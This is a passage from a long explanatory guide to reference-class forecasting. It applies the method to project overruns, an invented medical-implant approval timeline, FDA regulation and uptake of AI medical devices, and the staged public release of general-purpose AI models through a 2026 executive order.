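The Hong Kong government tested the method on 25 of its own completed road projects, according to Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*. The table shows how much time officials should have added to their estimates at three stages:

| Stage of the project | To have even odds of finishing on time | To have 80% odds |
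|---|---|---|
| Accepted in outline | 26% | 75% |
| Money earmarked for investigation and design | 22% | 53% |
| Ready to invite bids | 8% | 26% |

The researchers checked their cost figures by leaving out one project at a time and calculating the uplift from the rest. The uplift meant to cover half of all projects covered nine of 18, and the one meant to cover 80% covered 14. This shows that the roads resembled one another, but 18 roads from one department can't show how well the method works elsewhere.

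The evidence that the method improves forecasts is stronger for costs than for time. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average British cost overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the method was introduced. Part of that fall is automatic, because a bigger budget is harder to exceed. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, however, concludes that the method doesn't make cost estimates more accurate for very large public projects.

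*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles. Most of the comparisons it describes favour reference class forecasting over conventional estimates. But a study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to adopt the method, perhaps because the existing forecasts were already good. In a study of 420 Turkish buildings, it gave the best cost forecasts early on, but ordinary statistical models did better once the design was complete.

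Two studies tested reference class forecasting on time as well as cost. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that it beat two standard techniques on both, but Cantarelli and colleagues note that the comparison used a single construction project. *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts* (Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam) used 52 real projects. In its preliminary results, time forecasts improved by about four percentage points on average, and by almost seven when the researchers matched projects on five characteristics. The gain is modest and depends on how well the projects match.

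*Guiding the Hands of Time* (Pickar and Franck, 2023) considers accurate schedules generally unobtainable for American weapons programmes, because the people who know a new programme best tend to be optimistic about it and nobody can predict its managers' later decisions. It still recommends starting from past programmes. It suggests asking how long the work would take if everything went right, and then how much time to add as a hedge.

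### Correcting a 24-month promise

For example, in January 2027 the chief executive of the invented company with the asthma implant says the implant is "24 months from approval".

The forecaster restates the promise as a claim a stranger could check, such as "The FDA will have issued an approval order for the implant by January 2029."

**Splitting the wait.** The company plans to spend 12 months finishing its trial and application, and allows 12 months for the review. Its promise covers only the time to approval, so a patient who wants to know when a local surgeon will offer the implant must add the delay after approval.

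**Each part of the prediction needs its own reference class.** For readiness, the class could be small companies that were about a year from applying for approval of a new kind of implant. For the review, it could be the high-risk devices in the FDA's published decisions. For the time after approval, it could be novel products that had to wait for Medicare coverage.

To estimate the total wait, the forecaster can draw one past project at random for each part, add up the waits, and repeat this thousands of times to see how the totals vary. If a poor trial also tends to slow the review, both waits should come from the same past project. Adding the medians of the parts generally doesn't give the median of the total, and adding their 80% points usually gives too late a date, because few projects have long delays in every part.

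**Replace the single date with a range.** Suppose the forecaster finds enough similar companies with a record of the whole wait from promise to approval. Their median overrun ratio was 1.5, and one in five had a ratio of 2.5 or more. If the implant wins approval, its median wait is therefore 24 × 1.5 = 36 months, and there is an 80% chance that the wait is no longer than 24 × 2.5 = 60 months.

Estimating each stage separately gives a rough check on the predicted date. High-risk devices approved in the first half of 2026 had spent about 20 months in review on average, eight more than the company allows. With a review of that length, approval would come after about 32 months even if the company applied on time.

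Medians and 80th percentiles are safer than averages, because a few extreme projects can dominate an average. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) examines the costs of 11,011 projects. Among one-off projects that went over budget, a cost ratio of 4 was roughly half as likely as a ratio of 2. When large overruns are that common, the average has no stable value and tends to grow with the sample. Among projects built from repeated parts, such as solar farms, a ratio of 4 was only about a sixth as likely as a ratio of 2. Delays may not follow the same pattern as costs.

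**The prediction should include the chance that approval never comes.** If one in five similar companies never won approval, then 80 of every 100 did, half of them (40) within 36 months and 80% of them (64) within 60. The chance of approval reaches 50% when the 50th company wins it. Assuming approvals are evenly spaced between the 40th and the 64th, that happens at 36 + (50 − 40) ÷ (64 − 40) × (60 − 36) = 46 months, which is November 2030.

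If a share f of companies fails, a company has even odds of approval by the date when 0.5 ÷ (1 − f) of the successful ones have won it. That date comes at about 40 months with a failure rate of 10%, and after 60 months with a rate of 40%, as among the curriculum teams. If more than half fail, the odds of approval never reach even.

The correction depends on who made the prediction. The ratios came from companies' public promises, so they already include the usual optimism of chief executives, and correcting for it again would count it twice. If the 24-month prediction had come from a regulator or a panel of outside experts, the forecaster would need a set of past forecasts by similar people, who may err less or in the other direction.

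Knowledge of the company can also move the estimate, but usually not far. Suppose the forecaster is impressed by the company's engineers and would guess 26 months instead of the class median of 36. If such guesses have a correlation of 0.3 with actual waits, Kahneman and Tversky's correction moves the estimate only 30% of the way from the median to the guess, to 33 months. The range would narrow by about 5%, because its width is multiplied by √(1 − 0.3²).

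In January 2027, before there is any news to explain away, the forecaster writes down which signs should change the estimate. If the company completes its application by January 2028, most of the readiness risk is over, and the forecaster should estimate the remaining time from past reviews. In the FDA's fiscal 2024 group, first decisions without an expert panel took about 10 months on average, which would mean approval in November 2028. The 20-month average for approvals in 2026 would mean September 2029. The later date is safer, because a new kind of implant generally goes to a panel.

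After a major deficiency letter, the estimate should be extended by the time needed to do the missing work. If the FDA gives the implant priority or an emergency makes its approval urgent, the estimate should move earlier, provided the evidence can also be ready sooner.

Silence is also evidence. The table follows 100 such companies, on the assumption that nobody can tell which ones will fail:

| Months since the promise | Approved so far | Approved later | Never approved | Chance that a waiting company will ever win approval |
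|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 36 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 60 | 64 | 16 | 20 | 44% |

At the start, a company has an even chance of winning approval within 46 months. Among the 60 companies still without approval after 36 months, the median approval comes some time after month 60, so the expected wait is still more than two years. A company that has missed its date by a year is therefore seldom close to approval unless it can point to a step it has completed.

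### How the answer moves with the reference class

The result depends heavily on which projects the forecaster counts as similar. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects wrote for the British government, gives schedule overruns for several kinds of project, measured from the final decision to build. None of these projects needed approval of a new medical product, so they can't replace the class for the implant. But applying their overruns to the same 24-month promise, with the same one-in-five chance of failure, shows how sensitive the answer is:

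| Reference class | Projects | Median (months) | 80% point (months) | Even odds, with failures (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 25 | 34 | 29 |
| Software, worldwide | 1,318 | 24 | 38 | 30 |
| Roads | 340 | 27 | 38 | 31 |
| Buildings | 112 | 25 | 40 | 32 |
| Rail | 133 | 29 | 39 | 33 |
| Software, Britain only | 36 | 36 | 58 | 45 |
| The invented implant companies | | 36 | 60 | 46 |

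The two software rows differ by 15 months although they describe the same kind of work. A British forecaster could justify using the British class because it is local, or the worldwide one because it is 37 times larger. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* suggests that 20 to 30 similar projects are enough, a standard the British class meets. Servranckx and colleagues found that closer matching generally helped, even though it left fewer projects in each class.

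A forecaster who wants a particular answer could pick the class that gives it. The best defence is to choose the class before calculating anything and to write down why. If two classes are equally defensible, giving both results is more honest than averaging them. Here the forecaster could report even odds of approval in two and a half to four years, and an investor would still learn that the promise of two years is unlikely to hold.

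### Whether a new product has a reference class

Critics of reference-class forecasting object that the products people most want to forecast have no comparable predecessors. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) makes this objection about reactors and rules the method out when designs are radically different. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts, such as when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found, are essentially unique. Flyvbjerg concedes that unfamiliar technologies are harder to place in a reference class, but argues that most projects are new only to the people running them.

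Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, in *The Uniqueness Trap*, tested that argument on software projects. They asked the managers of 219 projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. The managers of 59 projects answered seven or higher. The researchers found in all 59 cases that someone in the same organisation or industry had done something similar before. One manager gave a ten to installing a standard warehouse program because it was the first installation in the Czech Republic, although the company had already installed the program in nearly 1,000 other places.

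Each extra point on the scale was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. The researchers conclude that believing a project is unique causes overruns, but managers may also have sensed which projects would be hard.

These findings are a good reason to distrust a company that says its product can't be compared with others. They don't settle whether that is true of a product like the first air taxi, because certifying a new kind of aircraft isn't routine the way installing a warehouse program is.

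Even a new product usually has some familiar parts, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend comparing those separately with past cases. An air taxi is new, but the FAA has long experience with test flights, factory inspections and airline certificates. The new parts, such as safety criteria that the agency still has to write, have no good reference class, so their time estimates need a much wider range.

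If no class of past projects matches, the figures for a less risky class can serve as a minimum. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to know how far the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear plants might exceed the estimate. No country had carried out such a programme, so the official proposed using Flyvbjerg's figures for roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a floor and revising them later. Data now exist on 16 projects to dismantle nuclear plants, which cost 34% more than estimated on average. The average overrun was 15% for roads, 26% for bridges, 36% for tunnels and 39% for rail. The borrowed figures were a fair estimate, though those for tunnels and rail were slightly too high for a floor.

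### Why one multiplier doesn't work

The right factor for correcting a promised timeline varies with the kind of project, its stage and the circumstances. Multiplying every timeline by 1.5 would be less accurate than choosing a factor for each project, but better than believing every promise.

Cost overruns, at least, differ widely between kinds of project. Across 11,011 projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that solar farms cost 1.01 times their estimates on average, defence projects 1.52 times, aerospace projects 1.60 times, nuclear power plants 2.20 times and nuclear waste stores 3.33 times. One correction factor therefore can't suit every kind of project. The factor also shrinks as a project advances. On the Hong Kong roads, the median schedule uplift fell from 26% for an outline to 8% for a project ready for bids.

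Some parts of the wait have time limits that stay the same when a company is late. In the fiscal 2024 reviews, the FDA almost always met its 180-day target, while the companies' share of the time varied enormously. If the implant company's 12-month review consists of six months for the agency and six for the company's answers, multiplying the whole review by 2.5 gives 30 months. Multiplying only the company's half gives 6 + 15 = 21 months, which is close to the recent average for approvals. Agencies do miss some limits, as with the deadlines for drone rules, so a forecaster should check how often an agency has met a limit before treating it as fixed.

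Emergencies can shorten the stages that usually run late. The superforecasters' predicted date for Covid-19 vaccines, January 2022, was already 11 months too late. Multiplying their predicted wait by 1.5 would have moved the date to November 2022.

A correction factor chosen by feel is often too small. Kahneman and Tversky warned that a corrected estimate tends to stay too close to the original, which acts as an anchor. Project planners traditionally add a fixed allowance, often 10% of the cost. On the Hong Kong road projects, a 10% allowance for time would have been less than half of what an early estimate needed for an even chance of being met.

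### Common mistakes and how they show

Adding a correction to a date that already includes a margin corrects it twice. In Hong Kong, estimates at the two earlier stages looked optimistic until the researchers added back the allowances that officials had made for risk, and then the estimates looked pessimistic. A British transport official said in 2012 that costs had come under control and that the standard uplift had become "too high against the actual delivery". Planners had probably learned to estimate better, which made the old correction too large. When Servranckx and colleagues enlarged the uplift to reflect how much past errors had varied, their time forecasts became about six percentage points worse on average.

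If a forecaster has corrected 20 dates and 16 of the products were approved before the dates the forecaster had given even odds, the corrections are too large. The forecaster can also ask the company whether the 24 months it promised include any spare time, and apply the ratio only if its past promises treated spare time the same way.

Counting only the projects that finished makes the predicted date too early. The Hong Kong class consisted of completed roads, which is reasonable for a government that rarely abandons a road at that stage, but not for young companies, which often run out of money. In the implant example, leaving out the failures would have moved the date with even odds of approval from 46 months to 36. If a class contains no abandoned projects, the source probably left them out. The class should also include unresolved forecasts.

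People also treat a target as a forecast. Pickar and Franck describe "aspirational" schedules, which are based on commercial or political needs instead of the engineering work. When Airbus's updated A320 sold quickly, Boeing promised a new version of its 737, the 737 MAX, by a highly optimistic date. Pickar and Franck attribute the aircraft's later trouble partly to the fixed timetable, which favoured software fixes over changes to the airframe. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

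A target often falls on a convenient date, such as that of an election, a trade fair or the Olympic Games, and doesn't move when the work changes. If a company redesigns its battery and still names the same launch month, the month probably didn't come from a calculation. Multiplying the time left until such a date by an overrun ratio makes sense only if the ratio came from similar targets. It is better to ignore the date and start from how long comparable projects took from the same stage.

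## AI in medicine

Forecasters have more past cases to study in medicine than in most other uses of AI, because the FDA authorised its first AI device in 1995 and lists those that followed. The field's best-known forecast, made in 2016, was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans.

### Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the 2016 conference Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence that people should stop training radiologists. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has already run off a cliff. The podcast Data Skeptic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious that in five years deep learning is going to do better", though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that Hinton spoke with extraordinary confidence and that the two other AI researchers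 on stage did not object.

Five years put the date in 2021, and ten put it in 2026. The score depends on what "do better" than radiologists means:

| Possible meaning | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI reads one kind of image better than radiologists do | Partly true: radiologists with AI found more breast cancers than radiologists without it, in a trial that did not test AI alone |
| AI does a radiologist's whole job better | No approved product does this, so the five-year date has slipped by over 59 months |
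| Hospitals no longer need new radiologists | False: demand has grown |

In May 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 about AI replacing radiologists and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists together to interpret most medical images, which would make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", as The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him.

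The narrow meaning fits the words about deep learning, which was then winning image recognition contests, but it doesn't fit the advice to stop training radiologists. Hospitals would still need radiologists for everything besides reading images, so the advice made sense only if AI would soon do the whole job. Gans therefore treats the prediction and the advice as separate claims, and anyone scoring them should too.

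### Radiologists ten years later

Demand for radiologists has risen 26% since Geoffrey Hinton's forecast, and nearly all of them use AI every day, according to *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez). Hospitals also lack people to run the scanners. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) puts the shortage of imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area at 600.

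*Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) reports that AI now helps radiologists find abnormalities, measure tumours and decide which scans are urgent, and that some systems draft a first interpretation. Wu warns that doctors can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. That is a reason to keep training radiologists even where the software reads scans well.

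Harrison.ai, which makes radiology AI, gives a much lower figure for use in *Closing the AI innovation gap*, estimating that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. Both figures could be right, since a radiologist who uses one AI tool each morning is a daily user even if the tool is used on only one scan in a hundred. But Harrison.ai was asking the FDA to loosen its rules, so it had a reason to make American use look small.

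### How the FDA clears an AI device

The FDA regulates AI that meets the legal definition of a medical device as it does other devices. Most AI devices are moderate-risk and take the 510(k) route, which relies on their similarity to a product already on sale. A low- or moderate-risk device with nothing comparable on the market can use the de novo route, which requires independent evidence that it is safe and effective.

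According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*, the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, and the latest decision on it was from 29 June. The list had 691 entries in 2023. It is incomplete because the FDA finds the devices by searching its published summaries for AI-related terms.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examines the first 691 such devices. The FDA cleared 668 of them through the 510(k) route, 20 through de novo and three through premarket approval. Only six had evidence from a randomised trial. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers a later version of the FDA's list, on which 78% of devices were for radiology. It argues that the 510(k) route allows weak evidence to carry over between products, because a new device can be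 cleared for its similarity to an older one that nobody tested thoroughly.

A forecaster should therefore expect clearance to come much sooner than proof of benefit. The number of cleared devices is also a poor guide to use. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, yet Harrison.ai put AI's share of American radiology work at 1%.

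Harrison.ai blames regulation for that low share. On 22 October 2025 it asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from the 510(k) requirement under certain conditions. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Its reasons included uneven performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

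Hospitals already have hundreds of cleared products to choose from, which counts against Harrison.ai's explanation. The company also says that AI assistance is far more routine in the European Union, Britain and the Asia-Pacific region than in the United States. If so, American rules may be part of the reason, but so may differences in how hospitals buy software and get paid.

AI also changes more often than a pacemaker. A maker that changes a device after approval generally has to apply again, which would slow down software that could improve every month. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers describe planned changes in advance, in a "predetermined change control plan". Congress authorised the plans in 2022, and the FDA finished its guidance for AI in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Getting from proposal to guidance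 took six years, even though most of the industry could be expected to welcome the change.

### The first AI to diagnose alone

*Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* describes how the American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes for American doctors' services, sorted medical AI into three groups in 2022. Assistive AI processes data for a doctor, augmentative AI makes recommendations that need a doctor's judgement, and the few autonomous devices perform a defined task by themselves.

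The first was IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic damage. Patients get a result without a doctor checking the image, and those who test positive go on to a specialist. In a trial of 900 patients, the software detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Unusually, the maker accepted legal liability for the software's errors.

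| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Decisive trial finished | 2017 |
| FDA permission through the de novo route | April 2018 |
| American Diabetes Association's care standards support autonomous AI for the eye exam | 2020 |
| Permanent billing code | 2021 |
| Share of diabetic patients whom AI had screened | Under 5% in 2019 to 2023 |

IDx-DR had a working prototype by 2017. The dates of the trial and the care standards come from *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, and the dates of the billing code and the screening share come from *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*.

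Getting a billing code after FDA permission took at least twice as long as getting permission after the trial ended. A 2017 forecast that the FDA would approve an autonomous AI within two years would have been right, but a forecast that such a system would examine most diabetic patients by 2023 would have been far off, even though the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. The screening figure includes two years before the billing code existed, so it probably understates use at the end of the period.

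### Waiting for Medicare

IDx-DR got its billing code quickly by the standards of new medical products. Among the 64 novel devices and tests that Sexton and colleagues followed, the chance of even nominal Medicare coverage was 11% within one year of FDA authorisation, 25% within three and 41% within five. The quickest took 91 days. About three-quarters still had no coverage as long after authorisation as IDx-DR took to get its code.

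The kind of product made a significant difference:

| Type of product | Covered within 3 years | Covered within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 39% | 56% |
| Diagnostic devices | 20% | 27% |
| Short-term treatments | 38% | 62% |
| Long-term treatments | 6% | 22% |

Software that reads scans most resembles the study's diagnostic devices. That group was small, and its true five-year chance could plausibly lie between 10% and 51%. The study also left out software that falls into no Medicare benefit category, a group that probably includes much medical AI. It is unclear whether Medicare will ever pay for those products separately.

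By late 2024 only two AI algorithms had permanent billing codes, according to *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*. One was for an eye exam, and the other estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. Five more had temporary codes, which record use but don't guarantee payment. Some tools need no code, because a hospital may buy software that saves its radiologists time and pay for it out of the savings. A forecast for such a tool should start from how long hospitals take to buy software rather than from Medicare's record.

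### Almost five years of evidence on mammograms

Gathering evidence from patients can take longer than getting clearance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods of breast cancer screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI determined whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and helped them find cancers.

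| Date | Event | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | First women join | 0 |
| December 2022 | Last women join | 20 |
| 2023 | Interim result on safety and workload | 21 to 32 |
| December 2024 | Two years have passed since the last women joined | 44 |
| 31 January 2026 | Full results | 57 |

ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports an interim result in which AI cut readings by 44%. Readings fell from two per woman to about 1.1, so AI replaced most of the second reader's work, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. A later analysis found that radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers.

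The main question, whether AI affects the rate of interval cancers, took longer to answer. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between one screening and the next, often because the first screening missed them. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women against 93, a rate 12% lower. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about √(82 + 93) ≈ 13, so a gap of 11 is not evidence that AI reduces interval cancers. The trial did show, as it was designed to, that AI was not worse by more than a set margin. Radiologists using AI also caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms.

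More hospitals could have shortened the trial's 20 months of enrolment, but not the two-year wait for missed cancers to appear. Covid-19 vaccine trials ended quickly because infections were common. In this trial, only about one woman in 600 had a missed cancer appear, and a better program would have made such cases even rarer.

The software was also almost five years old by the time the full results came out. A health service that requires this kind of proof will therefore always have to choose between an old product with evidence and a new one without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the trial's investigators think their results could justify using AI in screening programmes, especially where radiologists are scarce. A trial like MASAI takes at least four to five years from the first patient if buyers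 want to know about missed cancers, though two or three years may be enough if they care only about workload.

### Language models without a policy

By September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device based on generative AI, which produces new text or images, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The closest candidate was a patient app from RecoveryAI. In March 2026 the FDA gave it breakthrough status, which offers a company faster and closer contact with the agency but does not allow it to sell the product.

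Generative AI products are hard to test in the usual way. A program that looks for one disease in one kind of image has a fixed set of right answers, whereas a chatbot can receive any question, may give different answers to the same one and sometimes invents facts. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate these products. One idea in the paper is to assess a product's competence somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests first and confirmation in the clinic afterwards. The comment period closed on 19 October. According to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), patients, hospitals and companies had sent in hundreds of comments, and the FDA had yet to issue a policy.

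The wait for a policy on generative AI resembles the wait for drone rules. However, drone companies could not run an ordinary delivery business under the old rules, whereas existing device law already covers generative AI and companies can apply under it now. The first authorisation could therefore come before the policy. Forecasters should give its date a wide range and expect most such products to come after the policy. Change control plans took six years, which is one guide to how long the policy might take.

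### Payment before permission

Medicare can now pay for some devices that the FDA has not authorised. The FDA's *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that a maker can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements while its device is used in a Medicare programme for chronic illness. The maker must collect data on patient outcomes. Nextgov's *FDA announces first company to participate in health tech pilot* (2026) reports that the first participant, in July 2026, was Dexcom, whose glucose-monitoring software gives patients AI-generated health guidance. MedTech Dive reported four participants after Sondermind and Limbic, which offers an AI service for cognitive behavioural therapy, had joined.

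The FDA's *TEMPO Pilot Participants* says that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot. A company in TEMPO can truthfully announce that Medicare covers its AI, and a reader who knows that FDA approval usually comes before coverage would wrongly conclude that the FDA had approved it. The pilot can also make the post-approval lag negative. If Medicare starts paying in 2026 and the FDA authorises the device in 2028, the lag is minus two years. The scorer should record the two dates separately and mark the coverage as part of a pilot.

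### AI that renews prescriptions

American states decide who may prescribe medicines, and Utah has used that power to test AI. On 6 January 2026 it announced an agreement that lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The agreement relaxes some state rules for the company while the state monitors the results. It covers 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that doctors review the software's decisions for the first 250 patients and that the software must pass some cases to a person.

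If the review found no serious errors in 250 patients, the arithmetic used for driverless miles would give 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%. A review of that size may be enough to catch a badly flawed system, but it would probably miss a drug interaction that harms one patient in 1,000.

Doctronic's earlier evidence concerned diagnosis and treatment planning rather than prescription renewal. In July 2025 the company reported that its system reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five urgent-care video consultations, and that its treatment plan matched theirs in 99%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen is easier than diagnosing a new illness, but it depends more on the patient's history. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes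 how the state considered in May whether the software should have to see a patient's existing health record, and compared this with what doctors usually know when they renew a prescription.

Other states may not follow Utah in letting AI renew prescriptions. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* points out that a pharmacy elsewhere can't be sure that a renewal by AI is valid under its own state's law. Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title since January 2026. A forecast that AI would prescribe medicines in the United States by 2026 is right if a state pilot counts, but unresolved if the forecast meant ordinary practice. As with driverless cars, the first state may allow it years before the others, so a forecaster should name the state as well as the year.

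### Doctors who consult a chatbot

Some AI can be used in medicine without FDA authorization. The FDA regulates software intended for a medical purpose, but makers of general chatbots offer them for almost any kind of question, so a doctor who asks one about a patient's symptoms is generally not using a regulated device. That could change if the maker promoted the chatbot for diagnosis. A 2016 law also exempts software that makes recommendations to health professionals if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that they can check the reasons for themselves. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA has recently loosened its guidance on such software.

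If the law requires no permission, approved deployment starts with the first ordinary user and there is no review delay. A forecast that doctors would use language models to help with diagnosis could come true as soon as the models were good enough and on sale, but a forecast that the FDA would authorise one to diagnose patients is still unresolved. News reports can describe both events as "AI in the clinic", so anyone scoring a forecast has to check whether the product advises a doctor or the patient directly.

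Doctors' use of AI without official approval also leaves no official record. The FDA publishes the date of every device authorisation, but nobody records when a doctor first consults a chatbot, and a hospital that forbids the practice may not know how common it is. Anyone scoring a forecast has to rely on surveys, whose results may differ because one includes doctors who use AI to draft letters and another includes only those who use it to choose treatments.

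## The release of general-purpose AI models

The chatbots that doctors consult without FDA approval are general-purpose AI models, programs that can attempt almost any task involving text, from summarising a letter to writing software. Hundreds of millions of people were using them before the US government had any formal role in deciding when new ones were released. It took on that role in June 2026, when it forced one company to withdraw a model three days after release and asked another to hold one back.

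### Why chatbots needed no permission

Most software can be sold in the United States without the regulatory approval that a new medicine needs. Congress has never made an exception for general-purpose AI, and a president can't easily require approval alone. Just Security, a website on law and national security, argues that the courts would quickly block a compulsory permit for AI models unless it rested on an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

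Government testing was optional. The US standards agency, NIST, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not cover some leading developers and did not require anyone to publish the test results.

State laws don't require approval either. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models. Under it, companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and state bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have since drawn up similar rules. China is stricter, and has required developers of public chatbots to go through a government security assessment since 2023.

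A chatbot also skips most of the steps that come after approval for a medical device. Its customers already own the phones and computers they need, no insurer has to agree to pay, and no surgeon has to learn a new procedure. A new model can replace the old one in an app people already use, so an individual user can have it within a few hours of approval.

### From finished model to public release

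Companies still wait before releasing a model, mostly to test it and train it to refuse dangerous requests. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it said the model had finished training in August 2022. It had earlier said that the model behind the first ChatGPT finished training in early 2022. Anthropic has written that it trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before selling it.

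| Model | Starting point | General release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Trained in spring 2022 | March 2023 | About 11 months |
| GPT-3.5, the basis of ChatGPT | Finished training in early 2022 | November 2022 | About 9 months |
| GPT-4 | Finished training in August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude Mythos, then Claude Fable 5 | Mythos with selected partners, April 2026 | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 2 months |
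| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview, 26 June 2026 | Government clearance reported 8 July 2026 | 12 days |

The 2026 figures measure the wait from when outside users first had access, instead of from the end of training, so the full waits were longer. The table therefore can't show whether companies have become quicker.

The months of testing are readiness delay, since the company has not yet judged its product fit to sell. No regulator sets their length. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in the model's protections. By comparison, the FDA and applicants took an average of 320 days to reach a first decision on high-risk medical devices.

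### How fast people took it up at work

For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64. In late 2024, 23% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, and 9% used it every working day. Generative AI spread through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer had, counting from the first mass-market product of each. When use at home is included, it spread faster than either the computer or the internet.

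The researchers repeated the survey in August 2025, when ChatGPT was almost three years old:

| Technology | Counted from | Share of working-age Americans using it about three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM's PC, 1981 | 19.7% |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 30.1% |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 54.6% |

The comparison is slightly biased in AI's favor. A family in 1984 had to spend a large sum on a computer, whereas most people could try ChatGPT free on a device they already had. Anyone who asked a chatbot even one question during the year also counts as a user.

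About 37% of workers used generative AI for their job in August 2025, but it accounted for under 6% of all working hours. Radiologists have a similar gap between the number who use AI and the amount of work it does. Part of the reason is probably that employers, unlike people using AI at home, have to sign a contract, check what happens to confidential data and train staff. A forecast that most people would use AI by 2025 was therefore right, but a forecast that AI would do most office work by then was badly wrong.

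### The June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company offered it only to selected partners, who could use it to repair their own systems. The government's response was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review that works as follows:

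1. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides this, using a secret test of the model's hacking ability.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
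3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

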